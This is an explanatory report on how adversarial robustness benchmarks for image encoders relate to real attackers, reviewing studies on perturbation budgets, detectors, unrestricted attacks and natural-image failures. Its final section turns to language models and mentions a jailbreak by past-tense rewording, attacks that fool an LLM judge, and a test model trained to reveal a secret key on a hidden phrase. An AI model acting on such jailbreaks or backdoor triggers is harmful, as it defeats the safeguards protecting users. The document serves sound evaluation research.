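The tester scores an encoder on each task by dividing its mean at a budget of 4/255 by the clean score of one fixed, undefended encoder. The tester then ranks encoders by their lowest task score. The three task scores, the results at smaller budgets and the result for every image are also public. Within a task, two encoders share a rank if the paired interval for their difference includes zero. The share of perturbed images that people would relabel appears next to the score but doesn't change it, because that share is estimated from a small sample.

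The maintainers list each score with the date the encoder was last attacked. Every January, they attack the ten leading encoders again with the best methods published since that date. They do this sooner for an encoder if someone publishes an attack that lowers its score by more than a point. *AttackBench* can help them choose the attacks, because it ranks them by a single measure that combines how often they succeed with how much computation they use. The maintainers need to keep an encoder's weights to attack it again, so an encoder leaves the ranking if its developers withdraw them.

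## What a score says about real attackers

The attacker in the worked specification knows every weight in the encoder and its head, and can compute up to 1,100 gradients per image at each budget, but cannot change any colour value by more than 4/255. Most people who try to fool a real system have never seen the model's weights and may get only a few attempts before someone blocks their account, but they can crop a picture, cover part of it or send a different one.

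The benchmark's attacker knows more about the model and gets more attempts than most real attackers, but it can make fewer kinds of changes to the input. The first difference lowers the score, and the second raises it. A robust accuracy of 60% would be a lower bound on accuracy against real attackers if they were no better than the benchmark at searching for changes that cause errors and stayed within its perturbation set. It would be an upper bound if they searched at least as well and could also make changes outside that set. Most real attackers search less well but can make changes outside the set, so the score is neither bound.

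### When the score is too high

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) tested Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which was adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break the defence within that limit, and none had succeeded.

Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that people could still read the digit. Their attack freely changed the background outside a narrow margin around the strokes, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

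The second attack is closer to what an ordinary person could do. It uses far less access than the benchmark's attacker has, and it succeeds because the benchmark's perturbation set doesn't include a line across the picture.

### When the score is too low

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It fooled the network on every image, so the benchmark score would be zero. They then added a detector that rejects suspicious images. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns. A simple classifier, trained on clean and attacked images, then checks those measurements for traces of an attack.

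An attack now has to fool the network and escape the detector:

$$\text{success with detector} = \text{success without detector} \times \text{share of attacks missed}$$

AutoAttack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 7%, depending on the detector version. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because they are so easy to detect. They also found AutoAttack easier to detect at higher image resolutions.

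The detector did much worse against DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which both search for the smallest change that works. These attacks still succeeded 41% to 55% of the time, about as often as they would if the detector chose at random. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published scores imply that the detector also wrongly rejected about 2% to 10% of clean images in the tests against AutoAttack.

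However, an attacker can adapt to the detector. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on examples of each attack and tested it on the same kind of attack, which was not designed to evade it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, because any fixed method of attack produces images with recognisable statistics. When the attacker moves second, the attacker has the advantage. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors this way in 2017, and the detector in *The Odds Are Odd* failed completely against an adapted attack.

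The network with its detector is therefore probably not robust in the worst case. But someone who downloaded AutoAttack and ran it without knowing about the detector would nearly always fail. A benchmark score of zero for the network doesn't show this.

### What failing and passing show

When a model fails on an image, the tester has found a specific change within the budget that produces a wrong answer. Anyone can check the result by running the model on the perturbed image. If the original label is still correct, the model is responding to something that people ignore. The failure does not show that someone without the weights could find the same change, or that they would bother to look for it if an easier method worked.

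When a model passes a robustness test, the attacks in the test found no change to the input that makes the model fail. A certificate proves that no such change exists, but only within the perturbation set.

Suppose two image filters have robust accuracies of 0% and 60% at 4/255. A company choosing between them can conclude that the second is harder to fool with faint noise, at least for someone who has a copy of the model. This doesn't mean that 40% of real attempts against the second filter will succeed. To estimate that share, the company would need records of what people try against similar filters, how many attempts they make and how often they succeed.

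### Attackers with no reason to hide

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would limit themselves to changes that nobody can see. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image, altered so that nobody can tell | None found in 2018 |
| Content-preserving change | A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
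| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the attacker wants to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the match. Spammers write a new message to get past the filter rather than altering a given one.

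More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Many gave security as their reason, and Gilmer and colleagues examined the examples in these papers. In one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. This takes expertise and may fail in different light or from another angle, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always hides it from the car. In another, a driver alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver might want the plate to look normal to the police, but people reviewing the camera's photographs could still read a subtly altered plate, so obscuring it would work better than fooling the software.

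These examples show that small changes are rarely the attacker's only option, though they can still be the best one. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer and be easier to deny. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that does depend on concealment, because honest users must pass on altered images without noticing anything wrong.

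Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about text in 2022. A spammer needs readers to understand the message but has little reason to make the edits hard to notice, yet much research on adversarial text had treated imperceptibility as a goal in itself.

In the simplest attack in Gilmer's paper, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. This takes about 16 images on average against Bartoldson's CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies 6.32% of clean images, and about eight against Mądry's, which misclassified 12.86% in AutoAttack's tests. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier.

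Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument, and the paper includes his view. He argued that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. Errors found by following the gradient often have all these properties, even though random inputs almost never trigger them. He thought developers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks.

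A short calculation shows how this works. Let $c_0$ and $r_0$ be an ordinary model's accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, and $c_1$ and $r_1$ a robust model's. If the robust model is worse on clean inputs and better on attacked ones, it makes fewer errors overall when the share of inputs that come from attackers is above

$$q = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}$$

In the earlier tests of LLaVA on VQAv2, the original CLIP encoder gave 74.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, and FARE gave 68.3% and 30.5%. FARE therefore makes fewer errors than the original encoder only if more than about 17% of the images come from attackers. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 2%. Gilmer's paper gives a threshold of 7.1% for another defence.

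The calculation counts only attackers who behave like the one in the benchmark. If real attackers use other methods and the robust model does no better against them, the loss of clean accuracy isn't justified, however large the share of attackers.

### A contest without limits on the image

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers still receive the model's code and weights, but they can now submit any image they like. They win if the model confidently labels an image as one of the two when every human judge agrees that it clearly shows the other.

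The model can decline to answer when it is unsure, but it must correctly answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, so a defender can't win with a model that never answers. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

This design also solves the labelling problem, because people judge the attacked image instead of reusing the original's label. A defence that survived would be impressive, since nearly all real attackers have less access than these contestants and no more freedom over the image. But people have to judge every attack, and each model only passes or fails. If every model breaks within a week, the contest cannot show which is most robust.

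Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that moves or rotates the image. They expected some defences to be tailored to those three attacks, and so to do well in this round but fail against others.

### Attackers without gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) focused on access. They reviewed recent security research and presented three case studies from practice. Their material included entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors and 100 phishing pages that had escaped detection. They concluded that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They asked researchers to describe attackers more precisely and account for what each attack costs.

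A more recent example is network intrusion detection, in which software checks a network's connections for signs of a break-in. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), attackers can't see the gradients of these systems, and the systems don't answer queries from outsiders. The measurements the systems use also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients in a real intrusion.

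A lack of evidence for sophisticated attacks is a weaker reason to think they are rare here than it would be in many fields, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Even when defenders discover one, they see the input that got through but not the method that produced it. Still, attackers who can succeed with simple tricks have little reason to try anything harder, though this may change if defenders block those tricks.

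*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without access to gradients could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best.

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused on its own 79% of the accuracy loss that all four of AutoAttack's attacks caused together. But it needs the model's scores for each category and up to 5,000 queries per image. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after a single prohibited upload, so limiting attempts can protect a system more than keeping its gradients secret.

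Attackers can also easily get gradients when a system uses a public encoder such as CLIP, and perturbations made on that encoder can fool many systems that share it. White-box access is therefore a realistic assumption for the encoder, if not for the head or the filters around it. When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022, many security products used private models that their owners had trained. A company that builds on a public encoder today lets attackers compute gradients for part of its system.

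### The case for a narrow test

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini distinguished three goals that researchers may have: making models more robust in general, making them resist the worst possible attack, and making them resist practical attacks. He asked about the tests in common use, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more work on attacks and defences for practical systems.

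A benchmark with a budget of 8/255 is a poor test of practical security, but it can be a good test of whether researchers can build a model that withstands a worst-case search. The task is precisely defined, every team can work on the same version, and nobody has solved it. Carlini compared it with the development of the AES encryption standard, which took less than six years to produce a cipher he called "basically perfect". After a longer period, researchers working on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

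The small perturbation budget also makes the test easier to run, because testers can reuse the original labels. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm limit as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. This is correct if the goal is a model that no harmless change can fool. A faint pattern is a harmless change, so a model that fails on it has not reached that goal.

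It is less clear that a system needs this robustness to be safe in use. A cheque reader with no robustness to faint noise may lose very little money to adversarial attacks if a bank clerk compares each cheque with the payment. The same model would be a poor choice for a service that accepts unlimited uploads and acts on each answer immediately.

It also makes sense to give the benchmark's attacker full access even when real attackers lack it, because a defence that depends on secrecy stops working once the secret leaks. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) uses it to defend white-box testing. The paper adds that stronger access gives a tighter upper bound on robustness, which matters more for long-term research than a forecast for one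 product.

The argument for studying a toy problem depends on its solutions carrying over to other problems, and Gilmer and colleagues thought they did not. The best defences against small changes came from training directly on small changes, and the experiment with altered backgrounds shows how little this can help against other kinds of change. Robustness does carry over between similar kinds, such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes.

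### Robust CLIP under natural variation

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested whether the robustness of models such as FARE and TeCoA extends to images that nobody has perturbed pixel by pixel. They compared 22 models, including four ordinary versions of CLIP, six robust ones and four versions of SigLIP2, a newer family of image–text encoders from Google. They used three kinds of difficult image:

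- Objects with misleading text, such as a handwritten label with the name of something else. One collection, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of this kind, and the researchers also added text to ordinary images by computer.
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks consistently got wrong. People get about 90% of them right.
- Generated pictures of animals in odd situations, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. A search program had adjusted the descriptions until the resulting pictures fooled a classifier.

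Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Its accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, even though the two kinds of CLIP had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. SigLIP2 did best overall, in classification and in most tests of segmentation and question answering.

The images with misleading labels are the most relevant to real attackers, because anyone can make one with pen and paper. Heat maps of the regions that influenced each answer suggest why robust CLIP did not resist them. Its attention was smoother than ordinary CLIP's but still shifted from the object to the written words. Adversarial training against faint noise doesn't teach a model to ignore words, since a perturbation limit of 4/255 is too small to write a legible label on most pictures.

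Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make these natural weaknesses worse. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested but doesn't establish the cause. FARE and TeCoA both fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet alone, so some of the loss may come from the narrower training data rather than the adversarial training. Testing a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on the same images without perturbations would help separate the two effects. The groups also contain different models, so differences in size or design could explain part of the gap.

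The tests use fixed sets of images and do not search for the worst image for each model, so the results are average accuracies on difficult inputs. Jia and colleagues mostly tested frozen encoders with added heads, and warn that complete systems may behave differently. For someone choosing an encoder, these limits do not weaken the practical point that higher robust accuracy at 4/255 did not predict better accuracy on these images. In most comparisons, the models with higher robust accuracy did worse.

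### The same problem in language models

In early 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that the problems used to test language models had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They compared jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers. Researchers attacking a classifier had a reason to keep the altered image close to the original, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting way to get the answer "dog". A language model should refuse to give a harmful answer whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak has no original to stay close to, and tests usually allow any prompt.

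This makes the attacker's means more realistic but the search much weaker. Gradients are less useful for text, and Rando and colleagues reported that people still found better attacks by hand than programs did. A tester can't come close to the worst case just by running a longer search. Developers also often update closed models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same version.

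Success is also harder to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. That model makes mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. In the extreme case, a developer could use the same judge as a filter and block every answer it labels unsafe. The system would get a perfect score but could still give harmful answers that the judge labels safe.

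The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark deals with some of these difficulties by allowing its attacker only one prompt and no access to the weights. These limits make results easier to compare, but an attacker who can try many prompts may do much better.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and describe the two papers as complementary, so the papers differ mostly in emphasis. Theirs puts more weight on a remedy, which is to divide the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure. For example, a test could check only whether a model uses slurs when told to, because a program can detect slurs far more reliably than harm in general. They also want researchers to favour open models, shared leaderboards and versions of commercial models that stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

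One of their proposals is to test the attack instead of the model. Developers train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. The testers know a successful prompt exists, so if an attack fails to find one, the search was too weak. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the simpler check for images, an attack that can change the image by any amount, does not work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the prompt.

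They also give the main objection to their own proposal. A simplified test leaves out the input filters, output filters and account monitoring that real attackers have to get past in addition to the model. It can also miss attacks that nobody thought to include. People rather than automated searches discovered that rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most of the leading models of the time.

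Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of research but judge them by different standards. A paper about real security can be valuable if it demonstrates a serious weakness, even if it doesn't measure the harm precisely. For a paper that aims to advance scientific understanding, they recommend a narrow, formally defined problem, such as the small pixel changes used to test image classifiers. They ask researchers to state which aim they have.
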